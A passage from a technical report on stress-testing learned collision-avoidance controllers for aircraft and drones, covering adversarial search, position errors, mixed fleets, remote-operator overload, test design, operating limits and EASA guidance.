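The search had room to directly cause more failures with five hostile aircraft, but little room with one or two. A hostile aircraft's flight ends at its first loss of separation, so it can directly cause about two failures, its own and one other. Losses of separation between hostile and ordinary aircraft account for 1.84 of a possible 2 failures with one hostile aircraft, 3.52 of 4 with two, and 4.97 of 10 with five.

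Guo and colleagues don't explain the near-tie, but their tests with communication loss offer a clue. In those tests, one to ten additional aircraft can't receive information about the others and hold their speed. With five hostile aircraft and one out of communication, the search caused 9.11 failures and random actions caused 5.56. One aircraft holding its speed can hardly have made the controller that much easier to defeat, since adding it raised the failures from random actions by only 0.36.

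The search's result also dipped with two hostile aircraft. Adding one aircraft out of communication lowered it from 3.89 to 3.14, slightly below the 3.26 for random actions, and adding a second raised it to 6.03. The results for random actions rose steadily. If each test had its own trained searcher, bad luck in training would explain both dips. This is a guess, because the paper reports no repeated training runs, but it fits the numbers better than a limit on what five hostile aircraft can do.

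The reward may have made poor training more likely. A loss of separation earns 1 point and ends the hostile aircraft's flight, while staying between 3 and 10 miles from another aircraft earns a fraction of a point every 12 seconds. At half a point per step, following another aircraft for two minutes would earn 5 points, so the searcher could score higher by never causing a failure. A tester can prevent this by making a failure worth more than a whole flight of near misses.

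The search beat random actions in 11 of the 12 tests with communication loss. Its advantage was small when other causes of failure dominated. For example, with one hostile aircraft and ten out of communication, the search caused 8.09 failures, compared with 7.28 for random actions, and most of these involved ordinary aircraft and those out of communication.

Failures between two ordinary aircraft, which both follow the controller, are the most useful for judging it. When a hostile aircraft steers into an ordinary one, the ordinary one may have had no safe option. With two hostile aircraft and full communication, the search indirectly caused 0.34 failures per episode between ordinary aircraft, compared with 0.21 for random actions.

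Aircraft entered 4 to 6 minutes apart in every test, as in Brittain and Wei's tests, although the paper describes its traffic as high-density. Even at the lowest permitted speed of 156 knots, a 4-minute gap is more than 10 miles. The study varies the number of hostile aircraft and provides little evidence of how the controller performs in heavier traffic.

### Searching over settings

The search can also change the conditions of a whole run. Guo and colleagues let every aircraft follow the learned policy and searched for the speed limits that caused the most failures. Raising the minimum permitted speed or lowering the maximum leaves a controller that can only change speed with fewer ways to resolve a conflict.

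They used Bayesian optimisation, which suits settings that take a long time to test. From the settings tested so far, a statistical model predicts the number of failures at every untested one, along with the uncertainty of each prediction. The next setting to test is the one with the highest value of

predicted failures + k × uncertainty

A large k sends the search to unexplored settings, and a small k keeps it near the worst one found so far. After each test, the model updates its predictions.

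| What the search could change | Most failed aircraft found, search | Most failed aircraft found, random choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest speed | 1.60 | 1.00 |
| Lowest and highest speed | 5.40 | 2.60 |
| Lowest speed, number of hostile aircraft and their actions | 7.00 | 4.80 |

These are the worst results that each method found, and the worst of many noisy results usually overstates the true failure rate. If 20 settings all caused an average of 1 failure per episode, and each measurement had a standard error of 0.5, the highest measurement would typically be about 1.9. All six figures in the table are multiples of 0.2, which suggests that each setting ran for only five or ten episodes. The tester should rerun the worst setting in new traffic before reporting its failure rate.

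The random method in the last row was also a weak comparison. Its best result was 4.80, but five hostile aircraft acting at random averaged 5.20 in the earlier test, which used the normal speed limits. The combined search still beat that average, but by a smaller margin than the table shows.

### Searches from 2025 and 2026

Katz and colleagues report that adaptive stress testing has spread from collision avoidance to flight management systems, automated driving and language models. In recent work, the search also controls several vehicles at once. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) tests a ship's hand-written collision-avoidance system by steering two other ships. An earlier version with one hostile ship had found only near-collisions, but the new one caused collisions in 68 of the 100 traffic cases it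 had trained on.

To keep the hostile ships' routes plausible, the searcher sets at most five waypoints for each ship, with limited turns between them, and loses reward for abrupt course changes. The system under test can respond to only one threatening ship at a time, so adding a second hostile ship targets a known weakness. But the reward also changed between versions, so the second ship may not explain all of the improvement.

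Two other recent methods choose which scenarios to test first. In *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026), the tester states which value of each setting is most likely to cause failures and how confident they are, and testing gives priority to those values. This could save many runs when a controller rarely fails. But a tester who assumes the heaviest traffic is always the worst might not test light traffic until late, and in the Delft experiment one policy had its most severe losses of separation in light traffic.

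*Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025) trains a fast model to predict which scenarios will cause failures, corrects it as test results come in, and uses Bayesian optimisation to choose the next scenario. A poor initial model can slow the search in complex systems.

### Running a search at each load

A tester can repeat the search at each demand level of a load sweep, but more traffic gives the search more opportunities to find a failure. Two hostile aircraft among 10 form 16 pairs with ordinary aircraft, and two among 20 form 36. If a fifth of the aircraft are hostile at both loads, the number of pairs rises from 16 to 64. Keeping the number of hostile aircraft fixed is usually more useful because it shows how much harm one or two badly flown aircraft can do as traffic grows.

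Every load should get the same number of simulated runs, since a fixed computing time would allow fewer runs in dense traffic. The tester should then double that number and check whether the search finds many more failures. If it does, the search had not finished, and the loads can't be compared yet. A learned searcher should also be trained several times at each load. Otherwise, a dip like the one in Guo and colleagues' results could be mistaken for a strength of the controller.

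Comparing the search with random actions by the same number of hostile aircraft shows how much the search adds at each traffic load. Running the search against a geometric rule shows how many of the failures are specific to the learned controller. Lee and colleagues' side-by-side search makes this comparison directly. It can look for traffic in which the learned controller fails and the rule doesn't, then for the reverse. The search gets no reward for traffic in which both fail, which removes much of the advantage it gets from crowding.

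Failure probabilities can't be compared directly across traffic loads. Each extra aircraft adds events whose probabilities multiply, so even an uneventful run is less likely in dense traffic. The tester can correct for this by dividing a failure's probability by that of an uneventful run in the same traffic. If each pilot independently responds late 1% of the time, a run where two particular pilots respond late is about 9,800 times less likely than a run where none do, whether there are 10 aircraft or 20.

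Even then, the likeliest single failure may not show the effect of load. Suppose any two late pilots are enough to cause a loss of separation. The chance of at least two late responses is 0.4% with 10 aircraft and 1.7% with 20, because there are about four times as many possible pairs of late pilots. A search for the likeliest failure would find equally likely failures at both loads, even though the failure rate had quadrupled.

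A tester can check whether a failure depends on traffic density by replaying it while removing the other aircraft one at a time. If the failure still occurs with only two aircraft left, the controller has a weakness in handling pairs that happened to show up in dense traffic. The three-aircraft coordination fault in ACAS X, by contrast, would disappear as soon as any of the three was removed.

### Why a search needs sampling as well

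Searching for failures doesn't measure how often they would occur in service. With one hostile aircraft, Guo and colleagues' search caused two failed aircraft per episode, but the rate in service depends on how often an aircraft flies like that, which their experiment doesn't estimate.

Koren and colleagues point out that the most likely failure sets an upper limit on the likelihood of every other failure. This limit applies to each failure separately, not to their combined probability. If the most likely failure has a probability of 1 in 10,000, there could be 500 others with a probability of 1 in 100,000 each, which together would occur about once in 200 runs. The search may also stop at a failure that is only the most likely of its kind, and its probabilities are only as accurate as the models of pilots, sensors and weather used to calculate them.

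A search that finds no failures is weak evidence that none exist. Lee and colleagues found no near mid-air collision in 82 two-aircraft encounters, but could not tell whether none was possible or the search had missed one. Sitorus and colleagues trained searchers with three algorithms, and the searchers caused collisions in 68, 58 and 54 of the same 100 cases, so the weakest found no collision in at least 14 cases where the strongest did. A tester can make a search that finds nothing somewhat more informative by planting a fault, such as hiding one nearby aircraft from the controller, and checking that the search finds it, though this shows only that the search can find faults of that kind. Katz and colleagues note that neither searching nor sampling guarantees safety, since neither covers every scenario.

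Searching can find failures that random sampling might never reach in the time available. Lee and colleagues gave tree search and random sampling the same computing time on 100 two-aircraft encounters. Tree search found more near mid-air collisions as the time increased, while random sampling found none. A few reproducible failures are more useful for repairing a controller than many uneventful runs.

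The two methods also work well together. In the radio example, importance sampling greatly underestimated the failure rate because the altered traffic never included a missing message. If a search finds the failure caused by a missing message, the tester can raise the chance of one to 50%, keep the 50% chance of each pilot responding late, and weight the runs as before. On average, the estimate then equals the true rate of 6 in 10,000, with a standard error of about 7% of that rate after 1,000 runs.

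## Varying load together with other conditions

A load sweep varies the traffic and keeps other conditions normal, so positions are accurate, every aircraft follows the same policy and staff answer promptly. In service, heavy traffic can coincide with inaccurate positions or overworked staff. A controller that copes with each of these problems alone may fail when two occur together.

Suppose that drones on a route have to stay 100 metres apart, and that each drone's reported position can be wrong by up to 60 metres along the route. Two drones that appear 220 metres apart may then be only 100 metres apart. A drone with one neighbour can stay safe by dropping back until the gap appears to be 220 metres. But a drone merging between two others needs that gap on both sides, so the two must appear at least 440 metres apart. With accurate positions, 200 metres would be enough. The merging drone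 can therefore fit between drones 1,000 metres apart despite the position errors, but it can fit between drones 300 metres apart only when positions are accurate.

More neighbours also give the controller more chances to misjudge one. If errors independently hide each neighbour 2% of the time, they will hide at least one of five about 10% of the time.

### Conditions that are safe only one at a time

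These are invented numbers of near mid-air collisions per 1,000 episodes:

| Invented figures | Accurate positions | Position errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Light traffic | 1 | 2 |
| Heavy traffic | 3 | 40 |

If the limit is 5, the controller passes with heavy traffic alone and with position errors alone. A tester who changes only one condition from the top-left case in each test will never run the combination that produces 40.

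Two conditions interact when the effect of one depends on the level of the other. Here, position errors add 1 near mid-air collision per 1,000 episodes in light traffic and 37 in heavy traffic, so the interaction is 36 per 1,000. With 1,000 episodes in each cell, the 95% interval would run from about 23 to 49. Detecting a smaller interaction takes many more episodes, because the noise in all four cells affects the estimate.

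Whether there is an interaction can depend on the scale. If the bottom right cell were 6, position errors would double the rate in both kinds of traffic, so there would be no interaction in terms of ratios, but the controller would still exceed the limit. The tester therefore has to measure the combination itself.

### Drones with wrong positions

*Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, which Zongo and Wei published in July 2026, tests how a drone policy trained on accurate satellite positions performs when those positions are wrong. In each episode, about 65 drones follow routes of about 10 kilometres that cross and merge, and they can only change speed.

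What the policy sees is a mixture of the true traffic and a misleading picture of it:

observed = (1 − R) × true + R × misleading

R runs from 0 (accurate) to 1 in steps of 0.05. In the misleading picture, each position is off by up to 60 metres east–west and 60 metres north–south, and each speed by up to 2 metres a second. The simulation sets these errors so that drones look farther apart than they are, and drones that are closing in look as if they are separating.

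Zongo and Wei compared two remedies that need no retraining. Both first assume a level of error and work out the most dangerous traffic that would fit the observations. At an assumed level of 0.7, for example, this moves each drone in a pair 42 metres towards the other, so they appear up to 84 metres closer in each direction.

The first remedy shows the policy this more dangerous picture and lets it choose its own action. The second lets the policy choose from the uncorrected picture, then checks its action against a hand-designed safety margin, calculated from the more dangerous one:

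margin = distance² − 100² + α × (p · v)

As in the crossing example of the first section, p is the relative position and v the relative velocity, so p · v is negative when two drones approach each other. α sets how much the approach speed counts. An action passes if the margin one second later is at least 80% of its current value. If the policy's action fails, the filter substitutes the nearest action that passes, or the least bad one if none does.

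Correcting the picture worked much better. These are near mid-air collisions per episode, from 100 episodes at each level, with an assumed error level of 0.7:

| True error level R | No remedy | Corrected picture |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.08 |

Across the error levels, the average fell from 0.24 to 0.02, which the paper gives as a 90% reduction. The average closest approach in an episode rose from 250 to 375 metres. But the remedy depends on a reasonable guess about the error. With an assumed level of 0.1, near mid-air collisions were still frequent once the true level reached 0.25. When positions were accurate, the policy did worse with an assumed level of 1 than with no remedy, which Zongo and Wei attribute to false alarms.

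At 0.7, the increase with accurate positions, from 2 to 8 near mid-air collisions in 100 episodes, is less certain. If the true rates were equal, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 11% of the time.

Overriding the policy's actions made almost no difference at any assumed error level. At least one action nearly always passed the check, so a lack of options can't explain this. Zongo and Wei argue that the policy has learned sequences of speed changes that resolve a conflict over many seconds, and that overriding one step, based on a safety margin calculated one second ahead, disrupts the sequence. The results for α, the weight given to approach speed, support this explanation. With a higher α, the filter interfered with harmless encounters, and at the highest setting it did worse than no filter. The lowest setting gave somewhat better results, so a better-designed condition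 might have helped more. Overriding actions also has the advantage of using an explicit mathematical condition, which a regulator might require.

The study didn't vary the traffic, so it can't show whether position errors are more harmful in dense traffic, or whether the correction still works there. Doubling demand would create about four times as many aircraft pairs. If the policy handled each encounter as well as before, the 0.67 near mid-air collisions per episode at the highest error level would rise to about 2.7. A much higher figure, without a similar increase when positions are accurate, would suggest that traffic density and position error interact.

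The correction could also work less well in dense traffic, because it makes the airspace look more crowded than it is, and the apparent traffic may be denser than any in the policy's training. The correction also slows drones earlier and more often. If flights take 20% longer, there will be 20% more drones in the air at the same demand, by Little's law. Zongo and Wei mention the likely increase in flight time but didn't measure it.

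### Which errors to test

The frequency of errors matters as well as their size. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation* (Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues, 2026), a companion study from March, used the same error limits of 60 metres and 2 metres a second, and added heading errors of up to 5 degrees. Each second, the policy receives either the true traffic picture or, with probability R, a fully wrong one. The ordinary policy had almost no near mid-air collisions up to an R of about 0.25, but roughly 18 per episode at 0.95. The worst figure in the July study's table is 0.67.

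At an R of 0.95, both studies give the policy errors of nearly full size almost all the time, so switching the errors on and off is unlikely to explain the gap, but their direction might. In the March study, the formula picks the picture that the critic (the network's estimate of future reward) rates lowest, which would usually mean traffic that looks more dangerous than it is. In the July study, the errors hide danger. Perhaps false alarms do more harm because many drones then slow down for nonexistent threats and get in each other's way. The heading errors or differences in the traffic could also be responsible. A tester should include both kinds of error, and false alarms seem especially worth testing in dense traffic.

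How long an error lasts also matters. Zongo and colleagues retrained the policy with errors present, which cut its near mid-air collisions at an R of 0.95 to about 5 per episode. But their errors come and go independently each second, while a real attacker can shift a drone's reported position slowly and smoothly. They expect their improvement to be smaller against such an attack.

### Sharing the airspace with other controllers

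The controllers on other aircraft are also an operating condition. *Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Sharifi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) simulates two delivery companies over Frisco, a suburb of Dallas. Each company flies ten drones on two of the four routes. The routes merge in pairs and then cross. Each company either follows hand-written rules or trains its own policy, which it doesn't share. Policies train alongside the other company's drones, and all drones can change only their speed.

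In half of the pairings, company B has a weaker drone, with a lower top speed, lower acceleration and a sensing range of 750 metres instead of 1,000. The table gives averages over 300 test episodes. A near mid-air collision here means an approach closer than 100 metres.

| Company A and company B | B's drones | Near mid-air collisions per episode | Between the two companies | Flight time in minutes, A and B |
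| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rules and rules | weaker | 0.77 | 0.25 | 5.9 and 7.1 |
| Learned and learned | weaker | 0.22 | 0.15 | 7.2 and 8.9 |
| Learned and rules | weaker | 0.006 | 0.005 | 6.6 and 7.6 |
| Rules and rules | same | 0.53 | 0.30 | 5.1 and 5.1 |
| Learned and learned | same | 0.30 | 0.26 | 7.4 and 7.5 |
| Learned and rules | same | 0.14 | 0.13 | 5.5 and 5.0 |

Two learned policies were safer together than two rule-based policies, but a learned policy flying with a rule-based fleet was safest. One likely reason is that the rules don't change during training, so the learned policy can adapt to them, whereas two policies learning at the same time must each adapt to the other as it changes.

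Sharifi and colleagues call the mixed pairing less efficient than two learned policies because it earned a lower reward, although its flights were shorter. The reward also penalises changes of speed, which may explain why it was lower.

When both companies used learned policies, most near mid-air collisions were between drones from different companies. These accounted for 0.15 of 0.22 when company B had weaker drones and 0.26 of 0.30 when the companies had equal drones. The route layout can't fully explain this, because the share was clearly lower when both companies used rules on the same routes. A test in which every aircraft follows the same policy could therefore miss most of the failures that occur when a second operator is present.

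Some figures in the paper conflict. Each near mid-air collision removes two drones, so a rate of 0.30 per episode should leave at most 19.4 of 20 drones to finish their flights, but the paper reports 19.79. In the rows with weaker drones, the collision rate and the number of completed flights agree or nearly agree. According to the text, most of the remaining near mid-air collisions happen at the merges, but in the table, those of the learned pair with unequal drones happen at the crossing. The pairings rank the same with equal and unequal drones, so the ranking is probably sound, but the exact rates for equal drones are doubtful.

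Every learned policy also flew only with the partner it had trained with. If one company updates its software, the other company's controller meets a partner it has never trained with, even though nothing about its own aircraft has changed. Sharifi and colleagues trained with five random seeds, so this could be tested without any new training by pairing every company A policy with every company B policy. That would give 25 pairings, 20 of them between policies that had not trained together.

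Traffic stayed at 20 drones throughout. The researchers suspect that the remaining near mid-air collisions happen when traffic is so dense that one drone's manoeuvre confuses or delays others. Running the pairings at several demand levels would test that idea.

### Overloading the people behind the controller

Some controllers request human help when their uncertainty is high. The helpers' workload depends on the number of vehicles and how often each one requests help, and a single event can trigger requests from every vehicle at once.

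In an invented example, 800 driverless cars share 20 remote workers, who each take 30 seconds to answer a request and so can together answer 40 a minute. On a normal day each car sends one request an hour, for a total of about 13 a minute. In a power cut that turns off the traffic lights, each moving car sends a request every 15 minutes. The total rises to about 53 a minute, and a queue forms. Waiting cars send no further requests, so the queue levels off when 600 cars are moving and sending 40 requests a minute. The other 200 are stopped, and each stop lasts about five minutes.

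With 400 cars, the same power cut would bring only 27 requests a minute and hardly any queue. With 1,600 cars and the same team, 1,000 cars would be stopped. Neither a normal day with 800 cars nor a power cut with 400 would reveal the problem.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car requests confirmation from a remote worker and waits for the answer before proceeding. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog, and slow answers added to the congestion in some cases.

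In a later filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) says that some traffic lights were out by noon but caused its cars no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above normal, answers slowed, and some cars stood still at dark junctions while they waited. Waymo suspended the service about an hour later.

By Waymo's account, the surge of requests therefore contributed to stopped cars, but Waymo doesn't say in its filing how many. It reports 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help, and notes that some of these had other causes, such as congestion. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it seems to have confused stops with cars, since only 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area.

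SFCTA also reports that at least three cars hindered emergency services and that one ambulance lost 40 minutes. Waymo's phone line for emergency services was also overloaded. City dispatchers called it 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, and emergency staff waited on hold for 53 minutes in at least one case. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

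Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests for help from cars at traffic lights without power. Waymo can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there ask for help less often. Outsiders can't easily check how much spare capacity its remote team has. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote workers on duty for 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43, but doesn't include how often cars request help. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that Waymo and six other companies refused to disclose how often remote staff step in.

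A tester should simulate the support team as a queue with a fixed number of people, because giving every request the same delay would hide the overload. A similar limit applies in air traffic control if a person has to approve each instruction. If each aircraft needs an instruction every four minutes and each approval takes 15 seconds, one person can keep up with at most 16 aircraft. Conflicts per aircraft rise with density, so each aircraft would probably need more instructions in heavy traffic, which would lower the limit.

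### Choosing combinations when there are too many

Suppose a tester wants to vary demand, position error, the share of aircraft that another company controls, the time a person takes to respond, and wind. Four levels of each give 4⁵, or 1,024, combinations. Running 1,000 episodes per combination would take about a million episodes.

If every pair of levels has to occur at least once, 16 combinations are enough. No smaller number would do, because demand and position error alone form 16 pairs. In this plan, the row gives the level of demand, the column gives the level of position error, and each cell lists the levels of the other company's share, answering time and wind, in that order:

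| Demand | Error 1 | Error 2 | Error 3 | Error 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 2, 3, 4 | 3, 4, 2 | 4, 2, 3 |
| 2 | 2, 2, 2 | 1, 4, 3 | 4, 3, 1 | 3, 1, 4 |
| 3 | 3, 3, 3 | 4, 1, 2 | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 4, 1 |
| 4 | 4, 4, 4 | 3, 2, 1 | 2, 1, 3 | 1, 3, 2 |

Each of the three numbers takes all four values in every row and every column, so each value is paired with every level of demand and of position error. Any two of the three numbers also form each of their 16 possible pairs exactly once. For example, the highest wind and the slowest answers occur together only in the bottom left cell.

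The plan includes only a quarter of the possible triples, so it can easily miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions combine. It also measures the interaction between load and position error poorly, because the other three conditions change from cell to cell. Measuring that interaction well requires a second grid with all 16 combinations of demand and position error and everything else at its ordinary level. If level 1 is the ordinary level, the two plans share one combination, for a total of 31. With a third important factor, such as the other company's share, the second grid would grow to 64 combinations.

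The remaining tests should locate the boundary between passing and failing. If the position errors are 0, 20, 40 and 60 metres, and the controller passes at 20 and fails at 40, the tester tries 30, and then 25 or 35, depending on the result. Three steps locate the boundary to within 2.5 metres. Doing this at all four levels of demand takes 12 more combinations, for a total of 43 instead of 1,024. Combinations near the boundary need more episodes, since their failure rates are close to the limit.

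This halving relies on failures increasing steadily with the error, which isn't always true. In the July drone study, the corrected policy had more near mid-air collisions with accurate positions than with moderate errors, though this may have been chance. The second grid would show such a pattern if it includes the mildest level of each condition.

When a combination in the first plan fails, the tester can return its conditions to their ordinary levels one at a time. If the failures stop when wind returns to its ordinary level but continue when answering time does, wind is part of the cause and answering time probably isn't. This takes at most five more combinations per failure. It also shows when a single condition is enough to cause the failure, because in that case returning any of the others to normal makes no difference.

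## Deciding on operating limits and reporting the test

A load sweep gives a failure rate and an upper confidence bound at each load. To turn these into operating limits, the tester needs a tolerable failure rate to compare them with. Whoever is responsible for the airspace should set that rate before the test.

Suppose an air traffic provider will tolerate a loss of separation in 2 of every 1,000 hours that a sector is open. The simulator leaves out some causes of failure, such as a pilot mishearing an instruction, so the provider reserves 1 of those 2 hours for them. The limit in the simulator is then 1 hour in every 1,000.

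### From a sweep to a limit

The controller in this example and all its results are invented. It works in the imaginary sector from the section on choosing loads, which has a radius of 30 miles, a 5-mile separation minimum and a crossing time of 40 minutes. Its policy was trained with about 10 aircraft present. At each level of demand, the tester simulated 20,000 separate hours under the learned controller and 20,000 more under a geometric rule, and counted the hours with at least one loss of separation. The bounds are 95% upper bounds on the number of such hours per 1,000.

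| Demand per hour (invented) | Average present, learned | Hours with a loss, learned | Upper bound, learned | Hours with a loss, rule | Upper bound, rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 2.0 | 9 | 0.79 | 1 | 0.24 |
| 9 | 6.2 | 6 | 0.59 | 5 | 0.53 |
| 15 | 10.3 | 4 | 0.46 | 14 | 1.09 |
| 24 | 17.6 | 11 | 0.91 | 60 | 3.7 |
| 30 | 24 | 19 | 1.39 | 130 | 7.5 |
| 36 | 33 | 210 | 11.8 | 400 | 21.7 |

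The provider permits only loads at which the upper bound on the rate is below 1, so it permits the learned controller at 3 to 24 aircraft an hour. At 30 an hour, the measured rate is also below 1, at 0.95, but the upper bound is 1.39. If the true rate were 0.95, showing that it is below the limit would take about a million simulated hours.

The tester decided in advance to judge the loads in the order 15, 9, 3, 24, 30, 36 and to approve no load after the first failure, so the bounds need no correction for multiple tests. The result at 36 only shows how fast the controller deteriorates.

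The sweep did not cover the loads between these levels, and a policy can do poorly at a load between two that it passes. One check is to simulate another 20,000 hours, with the demand in each hour drawn at random between 3 and 24, and plot the failures against demand.

Demand in service also surges. Bad weather in an adjacent sector might, for example, send six extra aircraft into this one within ten minutes. With ordinary demand at 24 aircraft an hour, that would raise the number present from 17.6 to about 24, the average number present at 30 an hour, where the controller failed. To keep the number at or below 17.6 during such a surge, the provider would have to cap ordinary demand at about 16 an hour.

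That cap is cautious because the extra crowding is temporary. A direct test can justify a higher cap. In this example, the tester simulated 20,000 hours at a demand of 20, each with a six-aircraft surge. Ten of those hours had a loss of separation, which gives an upper bound of 0.85 per 1,000 hours. The provider therefore sets the cap at 20, although the controller passed at 24 in steady traffic.

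### When the rule is safer in light traffic

At 3 aircraft an hour, the invented controller passes, but nine of its hours had a loss, compared with only one for the rule. If the two were equally safe, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time. Groot and colleagues found a similar weakness in real experiments, and suggest that policies trained in dense traffic may not work below a certain traffic density.

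The provider could use the rule in light traffic, retrain the policy on mixed densities, or accept the difference.

Retraining avoids the need for a second controller, but the new policy may do worse in heavy traffic, so it needs a full new sweep. The mix of training episodes also has to be chosen carefully, because episodes with few aircraft supply little of the flying time. With 1 to 20 aircraft per episode, as Aziz and Wei used, about 59% of episodes would need to have five or fewer aircraft for those episodes to supply a quarter of the flying time.

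In light traffic, the learned controller has nine times as many hours with a loss as the rule, but the absolute difference is small. If the sector has light traffic for 2,000 hours a year, the learned controller would have about 0.9 hours with a loss and the rule 0.1, so using the rule would avoid 0.8 a year. If the provider changes controllers twice a day, or 730 times a year, one extra loss in every 900 or so switches would cancel that benefit. Showing with 95% confidence that switching is safer than that takes about 2,700 switches without an extra loss. If the provider can't run that test, it is reasonable to keep using the learned controller in light traffic, since it meets the limit.

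### Switching between controllers

Switching between controllers can fail even if each is safe on its own. Suppose the learned policy has slowed an aircraft to let another cross ahead of it. The rule takes over and detects no conflict, because the aircraft is now slow enough. If the rule returns aircraft to their preferred speed whenever it detects no conflict, it will speed this one up and recreate the conflict.

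*Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* provides some indirect evidence that interrupting a learned policy can be unhelpful. At its most cautious setting, the filter that checked each action overrode the policy in up to 100% of decisions when position errors were small, but this did not make the drones safer. But the filter intervened one second at a time, and a complete handover might disrupt the traffic less.

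Frequent switching increases the risk. At 9 aircraft an hour, the sector holds about six on average. If the system used the rule for up to six aircraft and the learned policy for seven or more, random arrivals alone would cause about three switches an hour. Switching to the learned policy at nine aircraft and back to the rule at four would reduce this to about one switch every two hours, if crossing times follow an exponential distribution. Switching at set times of day, based on planned demand, would require only two switches a day.

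It also matters who decides when to switch controllers, because if each drone switches according to the traffic around it, neighbouring drones will be running different controllers. The mixed fleets that Sharifi and colleagues tested were safe, but their learned policies had trained alongside the rule-based drones, so the result may not hold for policies trained without them.

To test a switch from the learned policy to the rule, the tester can save the simulator's state at random moments under the learned policy, continue each run under the rule, and compare the results with runs at the same demand that used the rule from the start. Any extra losses of separation after the switch come from the traffic that the learned policy left behind. The tester then repeats this in the other direction and adds switches made while at least one pair of aircraft is in conflict, since random moments in light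 traffic would include few conflicts. If switches during conflicts lead to too many losses of separation, the system could wait for a moment without conflicts, up to some maximum delay.

### Watching the load in service

The provider has to use the same measures of load in service as the tester used in the simulator. In the invented sector, these are entries per hour and the number of aircraft present. At 24 entries an hour, the tests had 17.6 aircraft present on average. If the sector regularly holds 21 at that demand, flights are taking about 52 minutes instead of 44, so the traffic is denser than in the tests even though demand is the same. The provider should also monitor the highest local density, because a new drone depot could concentrate the same number of flights on one route.

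Losses of separation are too rare to give a quick warning. At a rate of 1 per 1,000 hours, a sector open 500 hours a month would have one about every two months, so it could take many months to notice that the rate had doubled. Conflicts are much more common. If there are clearly more conflicts per flight than in the tests at the same demand, the simulated traffic was probably too easy, or something has changed since the tests. New software, new routes or a different separation minimum should also trigger new tests.

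When the load exceeds the limit, the provider should usually let fewer aircraft in, but the load takes time to fall. With 24 aircraft present and a crossing time of 48 minutes, one leaves about every two minutes. The number present falls to 18 in about 12 minutes if nothing enters, and in about 24 minutes if entries continue at 15 an hour. The provider therefore has to act before the number present reaches a level that failed in testing, and needs somewhere for waiting aircraft to go. Drones can wait on the ground, but aircraft already in the air need fuel and a safe place to hold.

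A simpler rule may be a poor fallback for overload. In the invented results, it does worse than the learned policy at every load of 15 or more. The rule is more useful when the learned controller's software fails or its inputs are unlike anything in training.

Human control is a realistic fallback only if people have enough time to take over. The tester can stop the learned controller at random moments, let all aircraft hold their speed, and record the time until the first loss of separation. If that time is less than a minute in 5% of cases and a person needs 90 seconds to understand the traffic, human control is not a safe fallback at that load. People also need to practice taking over, because otherwise they would do it only in emergencies, which are rare and involve the hardest traffic.

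### What authorities and standards ask for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is developing rules for AI in aviation. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) calls for evidence that a system works safely and reliably "within its declared operational domain". It suggests authorities ask what the boundaries of that domain are, whether the evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, and how the operator will detect declining performance in service. It also warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

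The paper doesn't specify the number of runs, the confidence level or the tolerable failure rate. A load sweep can help answer EASA's questions, but the applicant has to choose and justify the loads.

In its guidance, EASA also asks for evidence across the whole operational design domain (ODD), the conditions for which the developer designed the learned part of a system. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems*, describe this as showing complete coverage of the ODD with no critical gaps. This is manageable for load alone, but when several conditions vary together, there are too many combinations to test them all, so the developer needs to argue why a smaller set is enough.

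The operating domain of the whole system can also differ from that of the network inside it. According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), EASA's framework gives only limited guidance on how to derive one from the other. In the invented sector, the provider's limit is 20 entries an hour, which puts about 14 aircraft in the sector on average. But a surge on top of random arrivals could briefly raise the number to 28, so the network's domain has to cover at least 28 aircraft.

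EASA classifies AI systems by how much human involvement they have. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems act under human oversight, and Level 3 systems may act with little or no real-time human intervention. A policy that adjusts a drone's speed every second without supervision would be at Level 3.

EASA published its first proposed AI specifications, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, they cover systems that assist people or cooperate with them, so they would not cover that drone policy. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet published its responses in September. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reported that a second proposal was planned for 2026, and AVweb still described it as forthcoming.

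The latest version of EASA's concept paper, from June 2026, is more relevant to the controllers in this report because, according to EASA, it adds reinforcement learning and Level 3 systems. It is draft guidance, which EASA opened to comments for 10 weeks. The rulemaking could eventually affect air traffic and drone traffic service providers, which EASA lists among the organisations concerned.

EASA says it already applies the guidance in its first two concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for a particular product.

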